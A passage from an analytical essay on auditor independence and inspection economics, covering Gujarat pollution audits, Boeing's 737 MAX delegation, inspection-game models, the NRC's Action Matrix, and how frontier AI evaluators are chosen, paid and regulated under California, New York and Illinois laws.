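The result should apply best where conditions resemble those in Gujarat. There, a college could repeat a measurement a few days later with the same kind of instrument in the same outlet and get a comparable number. Dozens of certified firms could do the audits, and the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. An auditor who judges whether an AI company's safeguards are adequate produces no number that a second auditor could check so easily, and very few organisations could do the work. Duflo and colleagues also warn that in the longer run the people repeating the measurements might start colluding with the auditors. But the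 conflict of interest arises wherever the audited firm can reward a favourable report, and the Gujarat figures show how bad the reports can get even when every auditor holds a valid certificate.

### Which auditors report more violations

Evidence from many more countries comes from factories that supply clothes, toys and electronics to international brands. The brands publish codes of conduct on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety, and private auditors visit the factories to check that they comply. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits.

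Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the brand did. They also reported fewer when a member of the team had audited the factory before, which suggests that familiarity can make auditors more lenient even if the fee doesn't change. Teams with more experience or training reported more violations, and all-male teams reported fewer than teams that included a woman.

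These auditors were not randomly assigned, so some of the differences may reflect the factories rather than the auditors. For example, suppliers that pay for their own audits may be better run. The number of violations reported may also differ from the number in the factory, and nobody checked the counts independently, whereas the colleges did so in Gujarat. Still, the result on payment is consistent with the experiment, and the other results suggest that a brand that can't change who pays can still send a well-trained mixed team that has never been to the factory.

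### Boeing's employees as the regulator's delegates

In the United States, the people who check an aircraft for the government may work for its manufacturer. Airlines cannot carry passengers in a new model until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that the design meets safety rules, but the law lets the agency delegate much of this work. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, a manufacturer runs a unit of its own staff who review test plans and results and decide on the FAA's behalf whether the design complies.

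The reason is that the firm's employees have the expertise. An engineer who has spent twenty years on flight controls at Boeing knows things about them that few officials could learn from documents. Replacing such people would also be expensive. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

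Under an older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers, and they dealt directly with the agency. Under the newer programme, Boeing selected the members of its unit, and they reported to Boeing managers. The unit had about 1,500 members during the certification of the 737 MAX airliner, while the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 staff.

The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the nose down without the pilots doing anything. It relied on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing extended the software to work at lower speeds and gave it more power to move the tail. Faulty sensor readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

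An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not understood the software well enough to judge Boeing's assessment of it. Boeing had given pieces of information to different FAA groups, and nobody had put them together. The panel also found signs that Boeing had unduly pressured employees acting for the FAA.

*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. Several employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the authorised employees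 who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Delegation didn't cause everything that went wrong. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, and a company can deceive full-time officials too. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was an appropriate and effective tool, and recommended improving it. But the silence about the simulator test is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, because the delegates had the expertise that justified the arrangement and the information still didn't reach the regulator.

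In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept delegation but requires the FAA to approve each person a manufacturer proposes for its unit and to give the unit's members an FAA adviser they can consult. The law also bans managers from interfering with the members' work. The FAA must examine the safety of certain critical design features itself before it delegates any work on them. In late 2019, the agency had also begun inspecting new 737 MAX aircraft itself before delivery, and it returned only part of that work to Boeing in September 2025.

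An expert panel set up under the 2020 law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit to reduce opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate by affecting a delegate's pay or furlough ranking.

### Who pays the evaluators of AI companies

Much of the expertise in frontier AI is also inside the companies under review, and people who leave them often become their evaluators. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The companies still choose their own evaluators, and the evaluators are paid in quite different ways.

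Anthropic is paying Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, directly. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic said it was doing so because the work is important and urgent, and that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

Anthropic and Accenture were already in business together. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, which would help companies use Claude, and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. If Accenture's evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe, they could make it harder for their colleagues to sell services built on it. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that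 Accenture will also evaluate other developers. Accenture would have the same problem if it evaluated OpenAI. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), it had announced a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic.

Accenture's size may give it some independence. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be about $200 million a year, compared with Accenture's annual revenue of around $70 billion. Losing a client would hurt a small evaluator with only two or three clients more. But Enron also accounted for a tiny share of Andersen's revenue, so a more useful figure would be how much of its revenue Faculty, the Accenture business leading the evaluations, gets from Anthropic.

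METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, AFP reports. It is funded by donations, and said in August that it had raised $71 million in six months. According to El Destape, its donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, Pew Charitable Trusts and organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Donors who worry about AI are unlikely to reward METR for going easy on Anthropic's safety failures, but they may share Anthropic's assumptions about which dangers matter, and this could affect what METR looks for.

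Even with money from donors, METR depends on AI companies for access to their models and free use of them for testing, which the companies can withdraw. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that, after their investigation at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research said the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after future incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. The two nonprofits stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

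An evaluator that refuses every payment can still have a reason to avoid displeasing the companies it evaluates. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and AI companies, which no common set of rules corrects. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed protecting trade secrets by preventing evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would make leaks less likely, but it might worsen the imbalance, because each team would have only one company to work with and more to lose by upsetting it.

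Anthropic's system for granting access creates a similar incentive. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish, while METR, in the highest, can publish findings that the company can't veto. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review. A company has good reason to start a new evaluator on limited terms, and Anthropic may well promote the evaluators that criticise it most usefully. But SecureBio is writing its review knowing that Anthropic will decide whether to expand its access and rights.

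More than 100 researchers signed an open letter on 18 September 2026 that set minimum conditions for embedded evaluators, and the number of signatories later passed 200. The letter says that no frontier AI company may own or control an evaluator, and that nothing the evaluator receives may depend on what it finds. As quoted by AFP, it also rules out "other significant commercial business" between an evaluator and a frontier AI company. Accenture appears to fail this last condition if its joint business group and 30,000 trained staff count as significant business. METR appears to meet all the conditions.

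Anthropic also wants evaluators to have no stake in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. It compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. One large difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't dismiss them.

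The letter bans payment that depends on the findings, but a company could still pay a flat fee this year and hire someone else next year because it disliked the report. The same was true in Gujarat under the old rules, where no contract needed to mention a favourable reading. OpenAI also chose all four of its assessors. Mowshowitz criticises the terms but considers the assessors credible partners, so a company that chooses its own evaluators doesn't always choose weak ones. But if OpenAI later drops the most critical of the four, outsiders will struggle to tell whether criticism was the reason.

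### Changing who chooses and who pays

Regulators and companies have several ways to reduce an auditor's conflict of interest, and each leaves something undone.

| Remedy | What it changes | Costs and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | No single firm controls the auditor's income | Someone has to collect the money and set the fee, and too low a fee leads to skimped work |
| Assignment by a regulator | Firms can't shop for a lenient auditor | It needs many qualified auditors and an honest regulator |
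| Rotation | Auditors have less time to grow close to a firm | Each new auditor has to learn the business, and the firm may choose a lenient successor |
| Repeat checks | Auditors are more likely to be caught in a false report | The work costs more, and some judgements can't be repeated |
| An overseer of auditors | Auditors can lose the right to work | It needs legal powers and experts of its own |

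Pooled funding is an old idea. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than 20 German entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal explosion at a brewery in 1865. It became the first of the TÜV organisations, which now inspect products ranging from cars to medical devices. Because the association also insured the boilers, missing a crack could cost its members money. An inspector funded by a pool of AI companies would need a similar incentive to find problems, or at least a board that the companies don't control. Taxpayer funding would avoid this conflict of interest but would depend on annual budgets.

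The evidence for rotation looks weaker. Gujarat already limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at a plant, and the firm could give the next plant the same kind of report. Rotating individuals still seems worthwhile, given what Short, Toffel and Hugill found about auditors who return to a factory. Rotation is more disruptive when the work takes longer to learn. A newcomer can measure wastewater on the first day, but an evaluator may need months to understand how an AI company trains and monitors its models. For complex work, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year.

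After Enron collapsed, Congress left companies free to choose and pay their auditors but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee the auditors. Congress did not adopt mandatory rotation of audit firms, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of it. The board is a nonprofit corporation that registers auditors, inspects samples of their work and can fine or bar them. In 2024 its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits they reviewed, down from 46% the year before. In those audits, the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion, though the accounts may still have been right.

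*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of them in countries that refused to let the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspect them. Auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Countries that refused inspections may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that an overseer can make auditors stricter even when clients still pay them.

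Brundage and colleagues want a similar overseer for AI auditors. It would be a nonprofit that could withdraw accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. They also want disclosure of auditors' financial relationships, standard contract terms that make it harder for companies to shop around, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. The field has few experts, and waiting periods would keep some of the best evaluators out of it for a time. Disclosure is easy and can start at once, but it would do little to help readers of an audit if every available auditor has the same kind of conflict.

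Random assignment would be difficult in AI for now, because a lottery among a handful of evaluators with different specialities could send biologists to review a company's computer security. An independent body could choose from a short list instead. It could also pay a second team to repeat a random share of the first team's tests on the same version of a model, much as the colleges did in Gujarat. The second team could rerun a test for dangerous biological knowledge in a few days, but interviews would be harder to repeat because employees would already know what the evaluators were looking for.

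## How often to inspect and how much a failure must cost

Even an inspector the firm cannot choose or dismiss may change little if inspections are rare and failing one costs the firm less than obeying the rule. Economists since Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) have analysed the decision to comply as a calculation by the firm.

Let g be what the firm gains by skipping a safeguard. An inspector visits with probability p, a visit uncovers the violation with probability d, and the firm then pays a penalty F. A firm that cares only about money complies when its expected penalty is larger than its gain:

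p × d × F > g

If a firm gains $1 million from a violation, inspections detect half of violations and the penalty is $20 million, the firm complies when the probability of inspection, p, is above 10%. If the penalty is only $1 million, the expected penalty is $500,000 even when inspection is certain. More frequent inspections can't then make the firm comply, so the regulator has to raise the penalty or detect violations more reliably.

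The gain from skipping a safeguard can be much larger than $1 million. If an AI developer would lose $200 million by delaying a release, and inspectors again find half of violations, the penalty has to exceed $400 million to deter it, even with an inspection before every release. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which would not deter that developer by itself.

*Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) assumes that a firm that gets caught also loses its gain, which amounts to adding g to the penalty. Under this assumption, the necessary probability of a visit in the example falls from 10% to about 9.5%. With the $1 million penalty, the firm is indifferent between complying and cheating even if the inspector visits every time.

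Better detection can replace more frequent visits. If the inspector sees only paperwork and d, the chance that a visit finds the problem, falls from 50% to 10%, then p, the chance of a visit, has to rise from 10% to 50% to keep the same overall chance of detection. Two visits with independent 50% chances of finding the problem will find it 75% of the time, but repeating a visit doesn't help if the inspector misses the same clue every time. At Davis-Besse, the NRC's resident inspectors were on site throughout, so p was close to one, but d was close to zero.

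Inspectors can also mistakenly penalise a firm that obeyed the rule. If they do this with probability a, complying no longer fully protects the firm, and the condition becomes p × (d − a) × F > g. With a false alarm rate of 10% in the first example, p has to exceed 12.5% instead of 10%. An inspector who finds more violations only by accusing more innocent firms may therefore fail to deter violations.

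### When the inspector also has a choice

So far the inspector has visited at a fixed frequency, but inspections cost money. Hanna and Oliva (2010), in *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions*, put the average cost of an air pollution inspection at $2,000 to $5,000. An agency that expects a firm to comply would rather spend that money elsewhere.

An inspection game describes this conflict. The firm decides whether to violate the rule and the inspector decides whether to visit, each without seeing the other's choice. A visit costs the inspector c, and catching a violation is worth B to them.

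| | Inspector visits | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Firm violates | Firm expects g − dF, inspector expects dB − c | Firm gains g, inspector gets 0 |
| Firm complies | Firm gets 0, inspector loses c | Both get 0 |

Assume that dF is greater than g and dB is greater than c, so that the firm would comply if it were sure of a visit, and the inspector would visit if sure of a violation. If the firm were sure to comply, the inspector would not visit, to save the cost, and if the inspector were sure not to visit, the firm would violate. Whatever pair of definite choices they make, one of them would therefore do better by switching.

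The game has an equilibrium only if both sides are unpredictable. The firm is willing to mix its choices only when violating and complying pay the same, so g − pdF = 0, which gives

p = g / (dF)

The inspector is willing to mix only when visiting and staying home pay the same. If the firm violates with probability q, this requires qdB − c = 0, so

q = c / (dB)

If the firm's figures are the same as before, a visit costs $5,000, and a catch is worth $100,000 to the inspector, then p and q are both 10%. Among 1,000 such firms, 100 violate the rule. The inspector visits 100 firms, about ten of which are violating it, and catches five.

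If the penalty doubles to $40 million, the probability of inspection falls to 5%, but 100 firms still break the rule because F does not appear in the formula for q. At the old inspection rate, every firm would comply and the inspector would have no reason to keep visiting, so the inspector cuts back until cheating is as attractive as before. Kolokoltsov and colleagues trace this result to the political scientist George Tsebelis, who used inspection games to argue that harsher penalties change how often the authorities enforce the law but not the crime rate.

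The 10% can be the share of firms that violate the rule, so no firm has to choose at random. Kolokoltsov and colleagues also study a large population whose members copy whatever has worked for others.

The result depends on what the inspector wants. In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' version, the inspector keeps the fine, so a larger fine makes visits more worthwhile and also reduces violations. But paying inspectors from fines would also give them a reason to invent violations. Even in the simpler game, a higher penalty has some value because the agency gets the same compliance for half the inspection budget.

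Only d, which measures how good inspectors are at finding violations, appears in both formulas. Doubling it halves both the number of visits and the number of violations at equilibrium. Spending on training, instruments and access may therefore do more than raising the fine.

### Announcing the odds in advance

An inspector can avoid the equilibrium by committing to an inspection frequency before the firm decides whether to comply. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this inspector leadership. In the example, the agency could announce that it will inspect a random 11% of firms each year, whatever it expects to find. The expected penalty for a violation is then $1.1 million, which exceeds the $1 million gain, so firms do better by complying.

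The agency now makes 110 visits instead of 100 among the 1,000 firms, at an extra cost of $50,000, and violations fall from 100 to none. The agency has to publish the odds of a visit and keep the names and dates secret. Outsiders must also be able to verify the draw, because a firm that suspects the agency of quietly skipping visits is back in the original game.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends this to an inspector with a limited number of visits over a longer period. An inspected party who can count the visits obeys the rule until none remain, then violates it at every opportunity. For example, if a factory knows it gets two inspections a year and both have happened by September, it can break the rule until January without risking an inspection. The agency can avoid this by keeping some chance of another visit, however many it has already made.

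Commitment is attractive only if the inspector prefers compliance to catching violations. *Recursive Inspection Games* treats this as the normal case, because a caught violation means that inspection failed to deter it. But an agency may pay or promote its staff for the number of violations they find, in which case inspectors would do badly if every firm complied.

The agency also has to resist pressure to stop inspecting. After several years in which 110 visits found nothing, a finance minister could reasonably ask why they should continue. If the agency cuts them, firms have reason to start cheating again. Putting the minimum frequency in law makes the visits harder to cut, though legislators can still reduce the budget for them.

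Inspectors already announce their methods in some fields. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) assume that inspectors announce their safeguards procedures (checks of the kind used to verify that a country has not diverted nuclear material to weapons) to the inspected party beforehand. They show that, under reasonable assumptions, the party then complies. *Inspector Leadership*, a textbook chapter, notes that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases, although this alone cannot show that inspections were the reason.

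*Commitment versus Flexibility* points out that committing to a strict, uniform policy deters polluters but involves too much enforcement. An agency that adjusts how much it investigates to the size of a spill can save effort on small ones, but polluters can anticipate this and plan accordingly.

### Why firms comply when fines are small

American pollution control in the 1980s did not fit the deterrence condition. *Regulatory dealing* reports that firms complied a significant part of the time, even though the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued violations it observed and the expected penalty for the firms it did pursue was small compared with the cost of complying.

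Harrington (1988) offered an explanation in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*. He imagined a regulator who divides firms into two groups and gives the second more frequent inspections and higher fines. A firm caught breaking the rules in the first group moves to the second, and can return by complying. Firms in the second group therefore have two reasons to comply, since they avoid the fine and may also return to the first group.

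In this example with invented numbers, compliance costs $1 million a year. In the lenient group, inspectors have a 20% chance each year of catching a violator, which they then move to the strict group without a fine. In the strict group, the chance is 50% and the fine is $1.5 million. A firm that complies there returns to the lenient group after five years on average.

A firm in the strict group that looks only one year ahead will cheat, because the expected fine of $750,000 is less than the $1 million cost of complying. But a firm that cheats every year stays in the strict group and pays an average of $750,000 a year. If it complies instead, it spends about five years in the strict group at $1 million a year, then about five years cheating in the lenient group at no cost. That averages $500,000 a year, so complying while in the strict group is cheaper in the long run.

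The regulator in this example gets firms to comply half the time with a fine that would otherwise be too small to make them comply at all. But every firm in the lenient group is cheating, and the regulator can't fix this simply by keeping firms in the strict group for longer. If firms spent 90% of their time there, complying in the strict group would cost them an average of $900,000 a year. Cheating all the time would be cheaper, at $750,000, so firms would stop complying unless the regulator raised the fine.

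Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested Harrington's idea in a laboratory, where participants moved between two groups with different inspection rates and fines. Participants responded less sharply than the theory predicts. A simple model in which people have limited ability to calculate their best choice explained the difference. Regulators should therefore not expect everyone to comply when a fine is just above the theoretical threshold.

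Harrington also assumed that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. Raymond (1999) shows that the result may not hold when the regulator is uncertain about those costs. For instance, the strict group may fill up with firms for which compliance is so expensive that no permitted fine would persuade them to comply.

*Regulatory dealing* offers a rival explanation, in which the agency tolerates violations in some contexts in return for better compliance in others. An inspector might overlook late paperwork at one of a company's plants if the company promptly repairs a dangerous valve at another. In both accounts, an agency that seems lenient may be using its limited powers sensibly, although an agency that has become too close to the industry could look much the same from outside.

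### How the NRC responds to a reactor's record

The NRC uses graduated scrutiny of this kind in its Reactor Oversight Process. Beyond Nuclear, which campaigns against nuclear power, reports in *Reactor Performance* (2024) that the NRC adopted the process in 2000 and uses it to evaluate every operating reactor each quarter. The NRC bases each evaluation on its inspectors' findings and nearly two dozen performance indicators that the plant's owner submits.

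The NRC groups these results into areas of safety called cornerstones, such as events that could start an accident and the systems that would limit it. It colours each result green, white, yellow or red, in rising order of importance to safety. The results place the reactor in one of five columns of a table called the Action Matrix, which sets out in advance how the NRC will respond.

| Column | What puts a reactor there | How the NRC responds |
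|---|---|---|
| 1: Licensee Response | All results are in their expected ranges | Normal "baseline" inspections, while the owner deals with minor problems |
| 2: Regulatory Response | Performance in a cornerstone drops a little, as with a single white finding | The regional office adds an inspection to determine the cause |
| 3: Degraded Performance | Performance drops further, or another cornerstone declines | The regional office inspects more |
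| 4: Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone | Problems affect several cornerstones or persist in one | NRC headquarters gets involved and inspectors make a much broader examination |
| 5: Unacceptable Performance | The NRC no longer considers operation acceptable | The reactor may not operate |

Reactors on the same site can receive different amounts of inspection. The NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process* page lists Salem 1 and Salem 2, in New Jersey. Salem 1 was in Column 1 and received only baseline inspections. Salem 2 was in Column 2 because of one white performance indicator from the second quarter of 2016, so the NRC added an inspection.

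The Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts was in Column 4 because of three white findings, two from 2013 and one from 2015. White findings are less serious than yellow or red ones, but together these three met the NRC's criteria for a repeated problem. If the NRC had considered each finding separately, Pilgrim might have received only the response for a minor finding each time.

The Action Matrix gives owners reasons to fix problems even when the NRC doesn't fine them. Extra inspections take up managers' time, and the ratings are public. An owner whose reactor moves towards Column 5 also risks losing the income from its electricity. Because the NRC publishes the matrix, owners can work out the consequences of poor performance in advance, much as a firm can when an inspector commits to how often it will inspect.

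The NRC's system also differs from Harrington's model, in which firms choose to cheat. A nuclear plant's performance may decline without anyone deciding to break a rule, and the extra inspection can help an owner who doesn't know what has gone wrong. The NRC also keeps inspecting reactors in Column 1, even though they have good records.

The system works badly if the information that places reactors in columns is wrong. Some of that information comes from the owner, and inspectors can report only what they notice. Reactors with hidden problems will tend to stay in Column 1, where the NRC inspects least. The NRC's good opinion of the operator had a similar effect at Davis-Besse.

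NRC managers can depart from the matrix when they think it prescribes the wrong response. In April 2010, for example, the NRC's executive director for operations approved increased oversight of the San Onofre plant in California. This discretion lets officials act on evidence that isn't reflected in the ratings. But it also makes the response less predictable and could be used to treat a plant leniently, so managers need to record their reasons.

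### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

A second experiment in Gujarat tested what happens when a regulator simply inspects more often. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, ran it with the state's pollution regulator at the same time as their experiment on private auditors. The regulator's own inspectors made the visits and could trigger a closure order.

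The supplement to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes an experiment that began in August 2009 and covered 960 plants. In the year before the study, the average plant had received about 1.2 inspections, and roughly 40% of plants had received fewer than the rules prescribed. The researchers randomly chose 480 plants for extra visits and left the rest under the usual system. Inspections doubled at the chosen plants.

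The regulator could still choose where to send its usual inspections, but the extra visits went to plants chosen at random. Officials who decided how to respond to an inspection report did not know whether the plant was in the group assigned extra visits. Their later decisions support this, because they treated plants in the two groups alike when inspectors had found similar conditions.

The extra visits led to more citations, which are letters requiring the plant to explain a violation, but to few of the closures that cost a plant real money. In the final survey, about 60% of pollution readings at ordinary plants were within the legal limit, and the share was only 2 or 3 percentage points higher at plants with extra inspections. Average pollution was almost the same in both groups, and the small difference could easily have been due to chance. A letter reminding plants of their legal duties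 also had no significant effect.

Duflo and colleagues found that compliance rose significantly only at the legal limit, not at limits several times higher. Plants slightly over the limit may have made small improvements while the dirtiest kept polluting as before. Better auditing in the earlier experiment had the opposite pattern. An agency that judged inspections only by the number of compliant plants would therefore have preferred the programme that did less to reduce pollution.

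Random visits did little because they mostly went to plants that the regulator had no strong reason to punish. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on suspected heavy polluters. Half of all plants received less than one inspection a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The extra random visits found fewer extreme violations than the visits the regulator chose.

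One bad polluter in the regulator's files required four inspections and two closure orders in less than ten months. Inspectors visited the plant in September 2008, and the regulator ordered it to close in January 2009. The plant installed equipment that month, but after two more inspections the regulator ordered it to close again in May. The plant then changed its production process, and inspectors returned in June before the regulator let it reopen. A random visit to a fairly clean plant would seldom lead to this much work.

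To compare the two kinds of visit, Duflo and colleagues modelled how the regulator and the plants respond to each other, using the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities. In simulations, inspections that the regulator targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure depends on the model, because the experiment did not randomly assign plants to targeted visits, but it is consistent with what inspectors found on the extra visits.

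The regulator achieved this despite having poor information about plants. Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. With better information, the same inspectors could choose their targets more accurately.

This seems to conflict with the case for committing to random inspections because that case assumed all firms were alike, so the agency had nothing to gain by choosing among them. Gujarat's plants differed enormously, and the penalties fell mainly on the worst. A regulator can combine the two approaches by committing to visit firms with worse records more often, as the NRC does. It still needs some random visits, because if it only goes where it expects trouble, it won't learn about violations elsewhere. Random visits also give it an unbiased estimate of how many firms break the rules.

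The result also shows why p alone is a poor measure of enforcement. Doubling p does little if a violation usually leads only to a letter. The deterrence condition should also include the probability that the regulator imposes the penalty after finding a violation. If that probability is 10%, a $20 million fine deters a firm no more than a $2 million fine that is always imposed.

### What the calculation leaves out

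Firms have more options than the two in the deterrence condition, complying and cheating. *How Transplanted Institutions Diverge* studies a Chinese pilot scheme in which fines grew each day a violation continued. Small firms responded by cutting production, and large ones did more to reduce pollution. Firms with several plants moved production to places outside the scheme, so regulators who looked only at plants inside it would have overestimated the improvement.

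The timing of the penalty mattered too. China's daily fines came in two stages, so they generally began only if a firm failed to correct a violation after inspectors had found it. A firm that can avoid most of the penalty by stopping once inspectors arrive has little reason to comply earlier. The study's simulations suggest that the one-stage American design would have produced much higher compliance, with slightly larger output losses.

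Hanna and Oliva point out that equipment for cleaning air may move the pollutants into wastewater or solid waste, where they still need treatment. A firm may also comply only on the day of the visit, in which case even a thorough inspector will find no violations.

Managers may also misjudge the chance of inspection. In the first example, a manager who thinks inspectors visit 4% of firms expects to pay $400,000 and cheats, even if the true figure is 15%. Publishing inspection rates and penalties can correct this mistake. No penalty can correct a manager's false belief that the firm is complying, but an inspection can help by revealing the problem.

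Some harms are larger than any fine a firm could pay. If inspectors have a 1% chance of catching a violation worth $10 million to a company, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion to deter it. A company with assets of $100 million can lose no more than that, so its expected penalty is at most $1 million. Insurance or an advance deposit can make more money available, but an insurer will also have a limit.

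Deterrence is also a weak safeguard against catastrophe, because a few firms will violate the rule even when violations are made unprofitable. That may be tolerable when a factory sometimes emits too much smoke, but not when a mistake could kill thousands of people. For such hazards, regulators can require approval before the activity starts, as Britain does for oil platforms and the United States does for new airliners. The operator then loses income until the regulator is satisfied.

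The person who breaks a rule may not be the one who is penalised. A plant manager might earn a $50,000 bonus for finishing on schedule and leave before the company pays a fine. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992), in *The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement*, noted that American authorities had begun to penalise individual employees and officers more often, as well as their firms. An employee must serve a prison sentence personally, even if the company would have reimbursed a fine.

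Prison, the loss of a licence and public disgrace are hard to express in dollars, and people differ in how much they fear them. An engineer who would accept a large fine for the company might not risk losing the right to practise. Many people follow safety rules because they think it is right or because they don't want to hurt anyone. For them the gain from cheating may be negative, and they comply even if p is zero. Regulators can rarely tell in advance which managers feel this way, and inspections designed as if everyone will cheat may annoy the ones who wouldn't.

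## What law adds to a company's own safety commitments

Fines can deter a company only from conduct that the law forbids, and breaking a voluntary promise is often legal. Legislators can change this while still letting the company write the promise, by punishing false statements about safety, requiring the company to publish and follow a safety framework, or requiring an outside audit of whether it followed the framework.

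Suppose the managers of a chemical plant claim to test their relief valve every year. If the law punishes false statements, they risk a fine if they skip a test, but they can avoid that risk by making no claim. If the law also makes them publish a testing policy and follow it, they can't stay silent, but they can choose to test every five years. If the law also requires an audit, an outsider will check whether they did the test their policy requires. Under all three laws, the managers decide how often to test.

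### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, punishes false statements and makes companies follow their own safety frameworks. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the record of a later bill, summarises the central duty as requiring a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches certain safety matters.

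The framework has to cover subjects such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. The company sets the thresholds and safeguards itself and can change them, provided it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. This requirement partly answers Stelling and colleagues' complaint about unexplained revisions. But SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause almost eight weeks after the law took effect.

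SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether the company is following its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can sue over violations, but nobody has a duty to inspect. The attorney general therefore has to learn of a breach from the company's own reports, an employee or an accident.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these two laws and a third in Illinois as versions of one template.

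Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) explains that the law requires developers with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year to retain an independent third party for an annual compliance audit, which neither California nor New York requires. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin in January 2028, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

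According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), a new Illinois law requires companies to regularly send the state's emergency management agency summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Companies have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also sets requirements for auditors' access and for publishing audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

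The Illinois audit is a compliance review, so a company that promises little can easily pass. The company also hires the auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest as in Gujarat.

Utah state representative Doug Fiefia told a December panel that lawmakers in his state were considering mandatory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their auditors (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replied that lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure. His members may prefer fewer audits, but his point is fair because AI companies write most of their commitments in general terms.

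OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A company that already publishes a framework and hires evaluators gives up little by supporting such a law, which imposes the same costs on its less careful competitors.

### Rules for auditors that no company has to hire

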